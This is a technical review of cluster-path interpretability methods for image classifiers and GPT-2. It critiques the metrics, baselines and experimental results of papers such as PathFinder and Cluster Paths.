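The merger is clear, but it is weaker evidence for writing styles than it looks. L2_C7 holds over 97% of the zeros, so even a random split of the zeros into four groups at the earlier layer would show up as four streams running into L2_C7. Whether the four groups are real depends on whether they reappear when the earlier layer is clustered again, which the paper does not test.

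Reducing the number of clusters from 30 to 15 also forces some merging. The average number of clusters per digit falls from 3 to 1.5, while the number for zeros falls more sharply, from 4 to 1. However, the paper gives no chance baseline for comparison, such as a clustering of the earlier layer into 15 groups.

A real merger is still the more plausible explanation, because training pushes the network to give every zero the same output, and differences in handwriting do not help it do that. But the merger was not inevitable, since the last step of a classifier can correctly label several groups of zeros that never merge.

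Fewer than 3% of the roughly 5,900 zeros in the training set, or under 180 images, took some other path. İrsoy and Alpaydın use such rare transitions to flag outliers. A zero that ends up in a cluster of sixes may be badly written or wrongly labelled, and a person can check 180 images far more quickly than 60,000.

Some of these images, however, will be ordinary ones that lie near the border between two clusters. Running the test images through the same clusters could show how useful the flags are. The network misclassifies about 75 of the 10,000 test images, and if rare paths are a good warning sign, they should contain far more than their share of those 75.

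### Drawing the flows

In İrsoy and Alpaydın's Sankey diagrams, each layer is a column of blocks, one for each cluster. The width of a band between two blocks is proportional to the number of inputs that pass from one cluster to the other. The zeros appear as four bands that lead into one block, while an outlier appears as a thin band that leaves the main one.

*InstanceFlow* (2020) had already used the diagram to follow examples as their predicted classes changed during a classifier's training. More recent tools use it for clusters. *LayerFlow* (2025) links clusters of a language model's embeddings between consecutive layers. It finds the clusters in a two-dimensional projection of each layer, so the projection may cause some of the apparent moves. *LatentFlow* (2026) draws one diagram across the layers of a network that processes molecules and another across stages of its training.

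A band shows only a total, like an entry in the transition table, but both *InstanceFlow* and *LatentFlow* let the user select a single example and see its path.

A more serious problem is that an accidental band looks just like a reliable one. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2008), in *Mapping change in large networks*, addressed this when clustering about 7,000 scientific journals by who cites whom. They drew the changes between years as an alluvial diagram, a close relative of the Sankey diagram. For each year they also generated about 1,000 slightly altered versions of the citation data and clustered each one. Within each cluster they looked for the largest set of journals that stayed together in at least 95% of the versions, then coloured that set dark and the rest light.

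In 2001, a group of 102 neuroscience journals belonged to molecular and cell biology, 84 of them reliably. In 2003 the journals were still there, but only five belonged reliably. By 2005 neuroscience was a field of its own. Without the colours, the diagram would have shown no change in 2003 and then a sudden split.

The same approach would work for the digits, using random samples of the images instead of the altered citation data. If the four groups of zeros had large dark cores, the case for four writing styles would be much stronger.

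### Hats and rosy cheeks

For faces, İrsoy and Alpaydın used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and raised the number of clusters to 100 at one layer and 20 at the next. The labels they used included "wearing hat" and "rosy cheeks".

The hat label is much more reliable than the rosy-cheeks label. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 of the photographs and disagreed about hats on 14 and about rosy cheeks on 217. Most of the hat disagreements were about whether a scarf or visor counts as a hat.

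Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection, which should have identical labels. The hat label differed in 12 pairs and the rosy-cheeks label in 226. Their counts imply that when one copy had the hat label, the other had it 96% of the time, compared with only 73% for rosy cheeks. Two copies of a face should follow nearly the same path through a network, so a path that mixes rosy and non-rosy faces may reflect careless labelling more than the network's behaviour.

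Both labels are also uncommon among the duplicates, where about 3% of the images had the hat label and 8% had the rosy-cheeks label. If a quarter of the faces on a path had rosy cheeks, that would be about three times as many as expected by chance, even though most faces on the path would lack them. A chance baseline is therefore more important here than for the digits, where each class makes up about a tenth of the images.

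### Paths through time

The third network is a recurrent network trained on PenDigits, which records each handwritten digit as a sequence of pen positions. The network processes the sequence one step at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries forward information from earlier steps. Its paths run over time steps instead of layers. The digits 2, 3 and 7 begin with similar strokes and share a path at first, then separate as the strokes become distinctive.

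The recurrent network's split between the 2 and the 7 has a different cause from a split between layers in the digit and face classifiers. Those classifiers receive the whole image at the start, and later layers can only rearrange what earlier ones pass on. The recurrent network receives new information at every step, and the 2 and the 7 separate because the pen has moved in different directions. The split is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the network has reorganised information it already had.

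Researchers have clustered the hidden states of recurrent networks since the 1990s, usually to extract a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an objection that Kolen raised in 1994. Two hidden states in the same cluster may later diverge, even if the network reads the same symbols after each. The extracted machine's transitions then appear random, although the network is deterministic.

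Too few clusters can cause the same problem. Suppose a network has to accept strings of 0s and 1s unless they contain three 0s in a row. It has to keep track of whether it has just read no 0s, one 0 or two. If k-means puts the one-0 and two-0 cases in the same cluster, the next 0 will lead to rejection only some of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested automaton extraction on seven simple languages whose correct automata they knew. For each language, they trained ten networks from different starting states and tried every number of clusters K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 attempts per language. The extracted automaton classified every test string correctly in 75% of attempts on average, from 50% for the hardest language to 100% for the easiest. For five of the seven languages, accuracy was poor and erratic with fewer than eight clusters and much better with more.

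This is reassuring about k-means as long as K is large enough, but İrsoy and Alpaydın could not count successes this way because nobody knows the correct set of paths for PenDigits. When a cluster leads to several others on the same symbol, Wang and colleagues keep only the most frequent transition, whereas İrsoy and Alpaydın treat the rare ones as the interesting cases. Some of their outliers may result from clusters that are too coarse, and repeating the analysis with a larger K would help to identify these.

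### Replacing the network with its clusters

*PathFinder* has no measure of fidelity, which is how well the clusters predict the network's output. Two years earlier, Liu and Arık had proposed such a measure. They turned the clusters into a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network.

They first compress the activations at each chosen layer to 20 numbers and fit 15 clusters to the result. Membership is a matter of degree, so an image may belong 90% to one cluster and 10% to another. The surrogate then looks up how often each class occurs in each cluster in the training data. For an input x, a class y and the clusters z of one layer, its prediction is

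p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) × p(z | x)

where the sum runs over the layer's clusters. If 80% of the first cluster's members are horses and 10% of the second's are, the image above gets a horse probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The final prediction is the average over the layers, normally with equal weights.

Liu and Arık tested this on two collections of small photographs. The network had to choose among ten classes for the first collection and 20 broader categories for the second.

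| Test images | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 86.9% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories | 59% | 51% | 61% |

On the first task, the surrogate reproduced at least about 60% of the network's mistakes, which it couldn't have done simply by being a good classifier. It agreed with the network on 92.3% of the images but was right on only 84.5%, so both gave the same wrong answer on at least 7.8% of the images, compared with the 13.1% that the network got wrong. On the harder task, the surrogate disagreed with the network on 39% of the images, so an explanation based on its clusters would be unreliable.

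Even high fidelity would not validate cluster paths, because the surrogate adds up evidence from each layer separately and does not use the order in which an image passes through its clusters. The average also does not show how much of the agreement comes from the last layer, where the groups already mostly match the classes.

Liu and Arık also tested whether the clusters matched people's own sense of similarity. In 316 trials, 18 users saw a test image and twelve training images and picked the training image most similar to the test image. They chose an image supplied by the surrogate 130 times and one that shared the test image's detailed label 117 times, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose an image with the closest activations at a single late layer only 56 times. This supports using early layers as well as late ones to find images that look alike.

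In a second study, sixteen users saw photographs of magnetic tiles, the network's prediction of whether each tile was defective, and three supporting images from the training set. They rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5.

| Source of the supporting images | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| Similar images from the surrogate, with the predicted label | 3.91 |
| Similar images from the surrogate | 3.67 |
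| Random images with the predicted label | 3.01 |
| Random images with the same detailed label as the tile | 2.95 |
| Random images | 2.59 |

The gain is large for this kind of study. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between explainability and trust. But higher trust is only good if the predictions are reliable. Liu and Arık say their standard is whether people become more inclined to accept a prediction, and they point out that the prediction need not be correct. They do not report trust separately for the network's correct and incorrect predictions.

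The supporting images that led to the most trust in the tile study all came from the predicted class, and later work on similar-looking examples suggests that such images may lead users to accept wrong predictions. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, cite a bird identification study in which users saw examples only from the predicted species and accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions. In their own study with 60 users, they took each example from a different likely species instead, and users' accuracy in judging the predictions rose from 54.55% to 64.58%.

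## Cluster paths as an audit of image classifiers

An image classifier can do well on its test images by relying on an unreliable cue, called a shortcut. If most of the ducks in the training photographs are on water, for example, the network may learn to recognise water. One purpose of an audit is to find shortcuts before they cause errors on new images. *PathFinder* displayed the routes that inputs take through a network but did not measure how far to trust them. Kroeger and Bindschaedler added four metrics in *Cluster Paths* and looked for shortcuts in a small cat and dog classifier, a hair-colour classifier and a large vision transformer.

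The procedure runs k-means at a few chosen layers, leaving out the earliest ones. It needs little enough time and storage for routine use. On a laptop, clustering took under 30 seconds for 10,000 faces and under two minutes for 150,000 photographs, although recording the transformer's activations took about an hour and a half. Afterwards, the analyst needs to keep only the centroids, which take up less than 10 megabytes for a typical network, whereas deep k-nearest neighbours has to store the activations of every training image.

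### The four metrics

**Path complexity** is the product of the cluster counts at the L analysed layers, Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L. It is a proxy for how hard the explanation is to understand and does not measure whether the paths are correct.

**Weighted purity** measures how well the paths line up with the class labels. For a path γ with n_γ images, of which n_γ,j belong to class j,

purity(γ) = max_j (n_γ,j) / n_γ

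weighted purity = (1/n) × Σ n_γ × purity(γ)

where n is the total number of images. The result is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their own path. Dividing a path into smaller ones can never lower it, and a path with a single image always has a purity of 1, so a high score means little when there are many paths and few images on each.

**Path agreement** compares an image with a slightly altered copy. If the two receive different cluster labels at d of the L layers,

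agreement = 1 − d/L

and the reported score is the average over all images. With four layers, a change at one of them gives 0.75.

**Decision-alignment faithfulness** measures how well the path predicts the network's output. Each path becomes a row of zeros with a single one per layer to mark the cluster. With three clusters at each of three layers, L1_C0→L2_C2→L3_C1 becomes 100 001 010. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote (100 of them here), learns to predict the network's output from these rows on 80% of the images. Faithfulness is the share of the remaining images on which the forest g and the network f agree:

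faithfulness = (1/m) × Σ 1[ g(path of x) = f(x) ]

where m is the number of held-out images and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Like Liu and Arık's fidelity, this rewards the forest for copying the network's mistakes. Unlike their surrogate, the forest can use combinations of labels from different layers.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also use faithfulness to choose K, the number of clusters at each layer. They take the smallest K beyond which faithfulness stops rising much, provided that complexity stays manageable. They therefore report the faithfulness of clusterings they selected partly for scoring well on it.

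### Coloured patches on cats and dogs

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether cluster paths can expose a shortcut by planting one in the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. They added a coloured square 8 pixels wide at a random position in each image. In 90% of the images the colour matched the class, red for cats and blue for dogs. A small convolutional network trained on these images labelled 96.5% of similar test images correctly. When the researchers randomised the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

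A classifier that used only colour and guessed on the remaining tenth of the images would score about 95% on the ordinary set, so the network had evidently learned very little about cats and dogs.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered 10,000 images at four layers, with two clusters at each of the first three and three at the last. Nearly all the images followed one of three paths:

| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
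|---|---|---|---|
| L1_C0→L2_C1→L3_C1→L4_C1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| L1_C1→L2_C0→L3_C0→L4_C0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| L1_C1→L2_C0→L3_C0→L4_C2 | 416 | 431 | Roughly 80 to 90 of each of many colours |

The few images whose patch colour and animal conflict are much better evidence of a shortcut than the thousands in which they agree. The dogs' path contains only two red patches, so at least 50 of the 52 cats on it had blue ones. At most five images on the cats' path lacked a red patch, so at least 36 of the 41 dogs on it had one. These cats and dogs were grouped with the other species because of the coloured patch.

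Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the third path as typical of the randomised data, but its size fits a simpler explanation, that it holds the tenth of the ordinary images whose patches did not have their class's colour. These images share clusters with the red-patch images at the first three layers and separate from them only at the last. With two clusters per layer, a green patch has to be grouped with either red or blue, so this does not show that the network treats green like red until the last layer.

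Weighted purity was 0.96 on the ordinary test images and 0.54 on the randomised ones, almost the same as the two accuracies. If every image on a path gets the same prediction, the path's accuracy is the share of its images that belong to the predicted class. When that share is above one half, it is also the path's purity. The fall in purity is therefore not a separate finding from the fall in accuracy.

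Purity could not have revealed the shortcut on the ordinary images either, because a network that really recognised cats would also have had pure paths. The score fell only after the researchers randomised the patch colours, and an auditor can do that only for a cue they already suspect. The paths help instead by collecting images for a person to inspect. That person would easily notice blue squares across a group of dog images, but might miss a subtler cue, such as a faint hospital marking on X-rays. The experiment did not measure how often such cues would be missed.

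Two other techniques pointed to the same cue. With deep k-nearest neighbours, over 90% of a red-patch image's neighbours at every layer also had red patches, even in the randomised data. Saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output, marked almost nothing but the patch on images with red or blue patches. Saliency maps need no clusters, but they explain one image at a time, while cluster paths also show how many images the shortcut affects.

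### Testing whether a cue matters at a given layer

Accuracy collapsed when Kroeger and Bindschaedler changed the patch colours, which is causal evidence that the network depends on colour. They did not move an activation from the blue cluster to the red one to see whether the prediction changed, so the paths show only that the clusters and the outputs are correlated.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, describe a test that intervenes inside the network. They run a classifier twice, once on an image and once on a copy without the cue, for example a bird photograph with its background replaced. At one layer, they take the activations at the cue's location from the second run and insert them into the first, then let the network finish. If z is the score of the class predicted for the original image, the cue's withdrawability at that layer is

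W = (z with the cue − z after the replacement) / (z with the cue − z without the cue)

Suppose the score for "dog" is 8 with a blue patch and 3 without it. If the replacement at some layer lowers the score with the patch to 4, W is (8 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 0.8, so the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If the score stays near 8, W is close to 0.

Wang and Lu also measure how much of the total difference between the two runs lies at the cue's location. In the networks they tested, this share began to fall at layers where replacing the local activations still undid the cue's effect. At later layers, the replacement stopped working. They call this "evidence lock-in": the cue's influence can no longer be removed at the place where it entered, though it may still be removable elsewhere.

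In the cat and dog network, the test would work only at the first of the four clustered layers, because the activations in the other three no longer form a grid with positions to replace. An analyst could instead add the difference between the red and blue centroids to a blue-patch image's activation and see whether the prediction changes from dog to cat. If it did, the clusters would mark something the rest of the network uses.

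A planted patch is also an easy case because there is only one shortcut and the researchers know what it is. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses data that may contain several. It maps where in each picture the shortcut and the real task contribute, then groups images with similar maps. Across photographs of faces and birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions, some small groups contained a large share of the test errors. Finding such groups is a more practical standard for an audit than purity, because the auditor can examine them first. Cluster paths could meet the same standard if researchers reported the error rate on each path.

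### Predicting hair colour from the path

The second network sorts CelebA faces by hair into five classes (bald, black, blond, brown and grey) and labels 87% of the test images correctly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered 10,000 training images at four layers: the output of the convolutional part (4,096 numbers per image), two hidden layers (128 and 64 numbers) and the final layer (one score per class). With five clusters per layer, 625 paths are possible, but only 131 occurred. The ten most common paths contained about 60% of the images, and the forty most common contained about 93%.

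The random forest's agreement with the network depended on which labels it received:

| Cluster labels given to the forest | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Three earlier layers only | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 final clusters | 81% |
| All four layers, 10 final clusters | 88% |
| All four layers, 15 final clusters | About 90% |

With 2,000 held-out images, each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so sampling error doesn't explain the gain from 71% to 81%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the gain as a sign that the intermediate layers provide context about the network's decisions.

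A less interesting explanation is that labels from earlier layers restore some of the detail lost in clustering the final layer. The network's prediction is the highest of the five final scores, so the exact scores always determine it. The 71% is low because k-means groups faces with similar scores, and one group can include both faces that the network calls black-haired and faces that it calls brown-haired. Dividing the final layer into more clusters also restores some of this detail.

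The paper leaves unclear how much the earlier labels still add when the final layer has 15 clusters. It presents the 90% as a result for the whole path, but the caption of the plot it cites describes only the final layer. If the caption is right, the earlier layers add little when the final layer has that many clusters. The paper also gives no simple baseline, such as how often always guessing the most common prediction would match the network's output.

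Another difficulty is that the forest itself may account for part of the score. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) examined similar scores for methods that explain a prediction through concepts, meaning directions in a layer's activation space. It replaced the concepts with random ones, which should lower the score. One earlier measure uses a small neural network with about a million adjustable numbers to get from the concepts to the output. The agreement credited to the explanation came from this trained network, which in one version of the test matched the model's top prediction 97.6% of the time with random concepts and only 9% of the time with a perfect explanation.

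A random forest that sees only four cluster labels has far less information to exploit, so the problem is probably milder here, but the same check would still be easy to run. An analyst could pick five of each layer's activations at random as centroids, assign every image to the nearest one and train the same forest. If the forest still scored close to 81%, the result would show that images with similar activations get similar predictions, which is true of almost any classifier, not that k-means had found especially important groups.

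Kumar and Ahuja also argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible because it represents the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Few readers could follow the votes of 100 decision trees. A table listing the most common prediction for each of the 131 paths would be closer to how people would use the paths.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) does not use a trained surrogate. It applies k-means to the activations in each layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, and calculates how much pairs of clusters, one from an early block and one from a late block, jointly contribute to the output. For a photograph of two goldfish, the strongest pair covered the body of the upper fish and the third strongest covered the body of the lower one. For a tench, the two strongest pairs covered the fish, while others covered the grass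 and the edge of a net. These clusters group parts of images, whereas a cluster path assigns the whole image to one cluster per layer. Still, the same idea would let an analyst rank the links in a path by their contribution to the prediction as well as by the number of images that follow them.

### What the faces on a path have in common

Kroeger and Bindschaedler looked at the images on six hair-colour paths. Two of the blond ones differ only at the first clustered layer:

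- L1_C4→L2_C0→L3_C0→L4_C2 contains mostly women with dark-blond hair in front of warm, earth-coloured backgrounds. It also contains several brown-haired people whom the network called blond.
- L1_C3→L2_C0→L3_C0→L4_C2 contains platinum-blond people in front of plain black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the images shown.

They conclude that background colour and gender most likely overrode the true hair colour in the errors, but the paths cannot establish this. Dark-blond hair is closer to brown than platinum hair is, so a network that used only hair colour would also make more mistakes on the first path. The two groups also share every label from the second clustered layer onwards, so any effect of the difference in backgrounds on the prediction occurs within the later clusters, where the paths do not show it.

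Editing the photographs would help show whether the background affects the predictions. An auditor could replace a warm background with a white one, leave the hair unchanged and count how many predictions change.

Grey hair shows a similar pattern. One path contains men and women in pictures with yellow and pink tints, and another contains men with dark-grey hair in formal suits. These paths also differ only at the first clustered layer, so the convolutional layers may detect the suits without the classifier using that feature.

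Kroeger and Bindschaedler make a stronger case when they use the paths to find doubtful labels. One path of brown-haired men in business clothes included five who were labeled "black hair", though their hair looked like everyone else's. Another path held only eight images, all of very light brown hair in near-identical styles, and four counted as errors. A person who sees these faces side by side can quickly judge the labels without knowing why the network grouped them.

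### Noise, rotations and small shifts

Path agreement on the hair-colour network stayed at 97% or more under light random noise. Under heavier noise it fell to 90%, while 93% of the predictions remained correct. Kroeger and Bindschaedler therefore suggest that paths could be used to detect trouble before the network begins to make mistakes.

They then rotated, resized and shifted 1,000 faces. The right-hand column below gives the accuracy they reported. It appears to measure how often the prediction stays the same, because it is 100% for unaltered images even though the network labels only about 86% of validation images correctly.

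| Change to the image | Path agreement | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation of 5° | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Rotation of 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Resizing by up to 10% | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| Shift of up to 2% | 91.5% | 95.8% |
| Shift of up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All three at their maximum | 77.4% | 90.4% |

According to the paper's text, a 10° rotation with maximum resizing lowers agreement to 78%, but its table shows that those two changes lower it only to 87.2% without a shift. The shift is the main cause of the drop, since adding the full rotation when images are already shifted by up to 5% lowers agreement only from 80.6% to 80.0%.

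A 5% shift moves these 64-pixel-wide images by about three pixels. It doesn't change a person's hair colour, but it does change the first clustered layer, where the 4,096 numbers record what appears at each position on a grid. Bäuerle and colleagues summarised each grid before clustering to avoid this kind of sensitivity, while Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered the numbers directly.

An agreement of 80% over four layers means that 0.8 labels changed per image on average. Most of these changes could be at the first layer, though some later labels must also have changed, since about 9% of the predictions did. The paper does not report agreement for each layer, so the figures do not support its conclusion that the network's internal route to a decision is highly sensitive. The figures may mostly reflect the choice to include a layer that records position.

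The early-warning claim also has a practical problem. Path agreement compares an altered image with its original, so it cannot be calculated for new photographs that a classifier receives in use, which come without a clean copy. Testers can still use the score to check a network in advance, on alterations they choose.

### Paths through a vision transformer

The third network is ViT-Base, a vision transformer trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Kroeger and Bindschaedler grouped 150,000 images into 20 clusters at each of three of its blocks and into 100 clusters at the output. This allows 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 paths.

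Only 28,712 of the possible paths occurred, or 3.6%, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that the network concentrates its representations on a small fraction of them. This percentage exaggerates the effect, because 150,000 images could follow at most 19% of the possible paths. If the cluster labels at the four layers had been unrelated and the clusters equally large, about 137,000 different paths would have occurred. The actual number is roughly a fifth of that, so the paths do have structure, though some of the difference may come from unequal cluster sizes. Shuffling the cluster labels at each layer would give a fairer baseline.

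The 100 most common paths held 17% of the images, and the 1,000 most common held 47%. The other 53% were spread across the remaining 27,712 paths, an average of fewer than three images per path. Inspecting the 1,000 most common paths would be a large job for an auditor and would still miss more than half the images.

The paper gives no faithfulness score for the transformer. With 100 output clusters and 1,000 classes, each cluster covers ten classes on average. If the predictions were spread evenly over the classes, guessing the predicted class from the output cluster alone would be right at most a tenth of the time. Adding the cluster labels from earlier layers would help, but nobody has reported by how much.

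### Labels written by a language model

To find out what the transformer's clusters represent, Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared paths that differ at exactly one layer, which isolates what that layer's label adds. They showed grids of images from each set of paths to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to name, in one to three words, the visual feature that best distinguished each path.

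At the first clustered block, the answers were mostly about colour and texture, such as "cool blue hues" and "grayscale textures". At the next, one comparison produced "clear-sky backdrop", "cloudy backgrounds", "natural perches" and "manmade perches". Later answers were about settings, such as "water environments", and those at the output were about kinds of object, such as "kitchen vessels". This order fits the usual account of image networks, in which early layers respond to simple features and later ones to objects.

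Comparing paths that differ at one layer is sensible, but each label applies only to the comparison that produced it. "Natural perches" describes only the images in one cluster that also share three particular labels at other layers, and those images may well all be birds. The cluster also contains images from many other paths, and most of those images may have nothing to do with perches. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler combined the labels to describe a whole path, some of the results were very broad, such as "forms | shapes | light".

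Another weakness is that the request is worded as if the groups must differ, and a language model will usually describe some difference even between groups formed at random. A simple control would be to divide the images of a single path at random and ask the same question. Another would be to give a second person the labels, without the groups, and count how many new images they sort correctly.

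*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does more to address this problem, although it explains individual neurons, not cluster paths. For each neuron, it clusters the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly and compares each cluster with a list of possible concepts, using a model that places images and text in the same space. It treats the two best matches as hypotheses about what the neuron responds to, then verifies them. The language model's labels are an optional aid for Kroeger and Bindschaedler, who say that people could supply labels instead, but human labels would need the same checks.

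### Rare paths as a sign of unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on faces will assign a hair colour to a photograph of a house, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that such an input is unlike the training data. İrsoy and Alpaydın had flagged digits that made rare transitions between two layers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler extend the idea to whole paths, expecting an unfamiliar image to take a path that few or no training images took.

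Their detector works as follows:

1. At each layer, reduce every training image's activations to six numbers: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and length of the vector.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these summaries. This treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and each image belongs to the cloud that most likely produced it.
3. For each cloud, set a minimum likelihood that most of its training images exceed.
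4. Give a new image a cluster label at each layer, but replace the label with −1 wherever the image falls below the minimum.
5. Look up how often the resulting path occurred in the training data, and flag the image if the frequency is below a chosen threshold.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested three networks, trained on faces (CelebA), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). For each network, the task was to distinguish the kind of image it was trained on from seven other collections, two of them pure noise. The scores below are AUROC values averaged over the seven. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first two competing methods use the network's output probabilities, and ODIN also adjusts the input slightly to make unfamiliar images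 stand out.

| Familiar images | Highest output probability | ODIN | Deep k-nearest neighbours | Path rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector let through only 6% or 7% of the unfamiliar ones. This is a strong result, but a smaller share of flags will be correct in real use, where unfamiliar images are usually rare. If they make up 1% of 10,000 images, the detector will catch about 93 of the 100 but also flag about 495 familiar ones, so only about one in six flagged images will be unfamiliar.

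The results also do not validate the paths used to explain the cat, hair and ImageNet classifiers. Those paths came from k-means on the activations, whereas the detector uses a different algorithm on six summary numbers. The summaries leave out which neurons were active, so images of a cat and a truck could have the same six numbers. A detector based on the k-means paths would probably do badly on the transformer, where about half of the ordinary images lie outside the 1,000 most common paths.

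The detector's success may not come from the paths. A path that contains −1 will be rare almost automatically, so the minimum likelihoods at the individual layers may account for most of the success. Kroeger and Bindschaedler do not report how the detector performs without the −1 labels, or with those labels alone.

The paper uses 10,000 pictures from a pool of 300,000 random images to choose the number of clusters. One of the seven test collections comes from the same pool, so the detector had an advantage on that one. This has little direct effect on the averages, since leaving out a perfect score on one collection would lower an average of 0.97 by only about 0.005. But tuning on real photographs from outside the training set may also have helped with the other photographic collections, and the paper does not mention tuning the rival methods in a similar way.

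One of the seven collections, STL-10, raises doubt about what the detector responds to. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, including cats, dogs and ships, and differs mainly in the source and size of its photographs. To average 0.97 over the seven collections, the detector must have scored above 0.75 on STL-10. It therefore treats many photographs of familiar animals and vehicles as unfamiliar, probably because of differences in image quality. That may help someone notice that a camera has changed, but it would be a nuisance for someone who wants to be alerted only to new kinds of object.

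### Limits and missing checks

Kroeger and Bindschaedler state several limits of the method. A cluster label discards an image's exact distance from the centroid, so images near the edge of a cluster can share a path despite subtle differences. They suggest that this loss of detail is why faithfulness levels off at about 90%. K-means may also miss groups with complicated shapes, and the number of possible paths grows quickly with every added layer. For language models and recurrent networks, the analyst would also have to decide which tokens or time steps to cluster. Kroeger and Bindschaedler warn that the explanations can mislead people in safety-critical uses and recommend combining them with other methods.

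They also acknowledge that they chose the detector's layers by intuition rather than extensive testing. The choice of layers matters a lot for the hair-colour network, because including the convolutional output affects both the path agreement and the backgrounds and suits that seemed to distinguish the paths.

The most important missing check is whether clustering again with a different random seed would produce similar paths. The experiments fixed every seed at 0, so other people can reproduce the numbers but can't tell how much they would vary with the seed. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared their method with CRAFT, a rival that finds concepts in patches of images, they ran CRAFT with two seeds and measured how well its concepts matched. They report no such comparison for their own clusters. No independent replication seems to have tested this yet, although repeating the hair-colour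 clustering with ten different seeds would take about five minutes on the laptop they used.

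## Words moving from meaning to grammar in GPT-2

In June 2025, Andrew Smigaj, an independent researcher, used cluster paths to follow words through a language model. His method, Concept Trajectory Analysis, builds cluster paths with unique labels, divides the layers into windows and uses a language model to name the clusters. The main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Smigaj ran 1,228 words through it, choosing words that are a single token in GPT-2 so that each has one activation per layer.

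According to the abstract, the words group by meaning in the early layers and by grammatical class in the later ones, and 48.5% of them, or about 596 words, converge on routes that words of the same class share. How much these figures mean depends partly on details that remain unverified: whether GPT-2 received each word alone, how many clusters each layer had, and whether the same routes reappear with a different random seed.

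### Windows of layers

The smallest version of GPT-2 has twelve layers, so with three clusters at each layer there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible paths. 1,228 words can cover at most 0.2% of them. Many words could have their own path because they differ from similar words at a single layer.

Windowed analysis divides the path into shorter stretches, for example layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. Each stretch has only 3⁴ = 81 possible paths, or about 15 words per path on average, which makes it easier to see what the words on a path have in common. An analyst could then locate a shift from meaning to grammar as follows:

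1. Give each word a semantic category, such as animal or tool, and a grammatical class, such as noun or verb.
2. In each window, measure how well the paths predict each of the two labels, using a score that corrects for chance, such as adjusted mutual information.
3. Find the first window in which grammar scores higher than meaning.

Suppose meaning scores 0.40, 0.30 and 0.12 in the three windows, and grammar scores 0.15, 0.28 and 0.35. Grammar overtakes meaning between the middle window and the last, but this doesn't have to reflect a sudden change there, since grammar gained more between the first two windows than between the last two.

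Separate windows also miss the steps from layer 4 to 5 and from layer 8 to 9. Each step falls between two windows, so neither window's paths show which words changed groups. Sliding the window one layer at a time solves this, and the transition table for the layers on either side of the step then shows which words moved.

The labels for meaning and grammar also overlap, because animal names are all nouns. A cluster of only animals is therefore pure by both labels. A cleaner test would use only nouns. If the shift is real, animals and tools should be in different clusters in the early layers and mixed together in the late ones.

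### The size of the effect

The 48.5% is hard to judge without knowing the number of clusters. If the last layer has only two, at least one must hold half the words or more, whatever GPT-2 does. Which words are on the list also matters. If 60% of them were nouns, a route with 65% nouns would look like a noun route but barely differ from the list as a whole.

The abstract's statistical evidence is a chi-square of 95.90. The chi-square statistic compares the number of words in each cell of a table, here grammatical class against route, with the number expected if the two were unrelated:

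χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

It grows with the number of words, so even a weak relation produces a large value when the list is long. Cramér's V corrects for this:

V = √( χ² / (N × (m − 1)) )

where N is the number of words and m is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the strongest possible relation). If all 1,228 words entered the test, the values are:

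| Rows or columns, whichever is fewer | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.16 |

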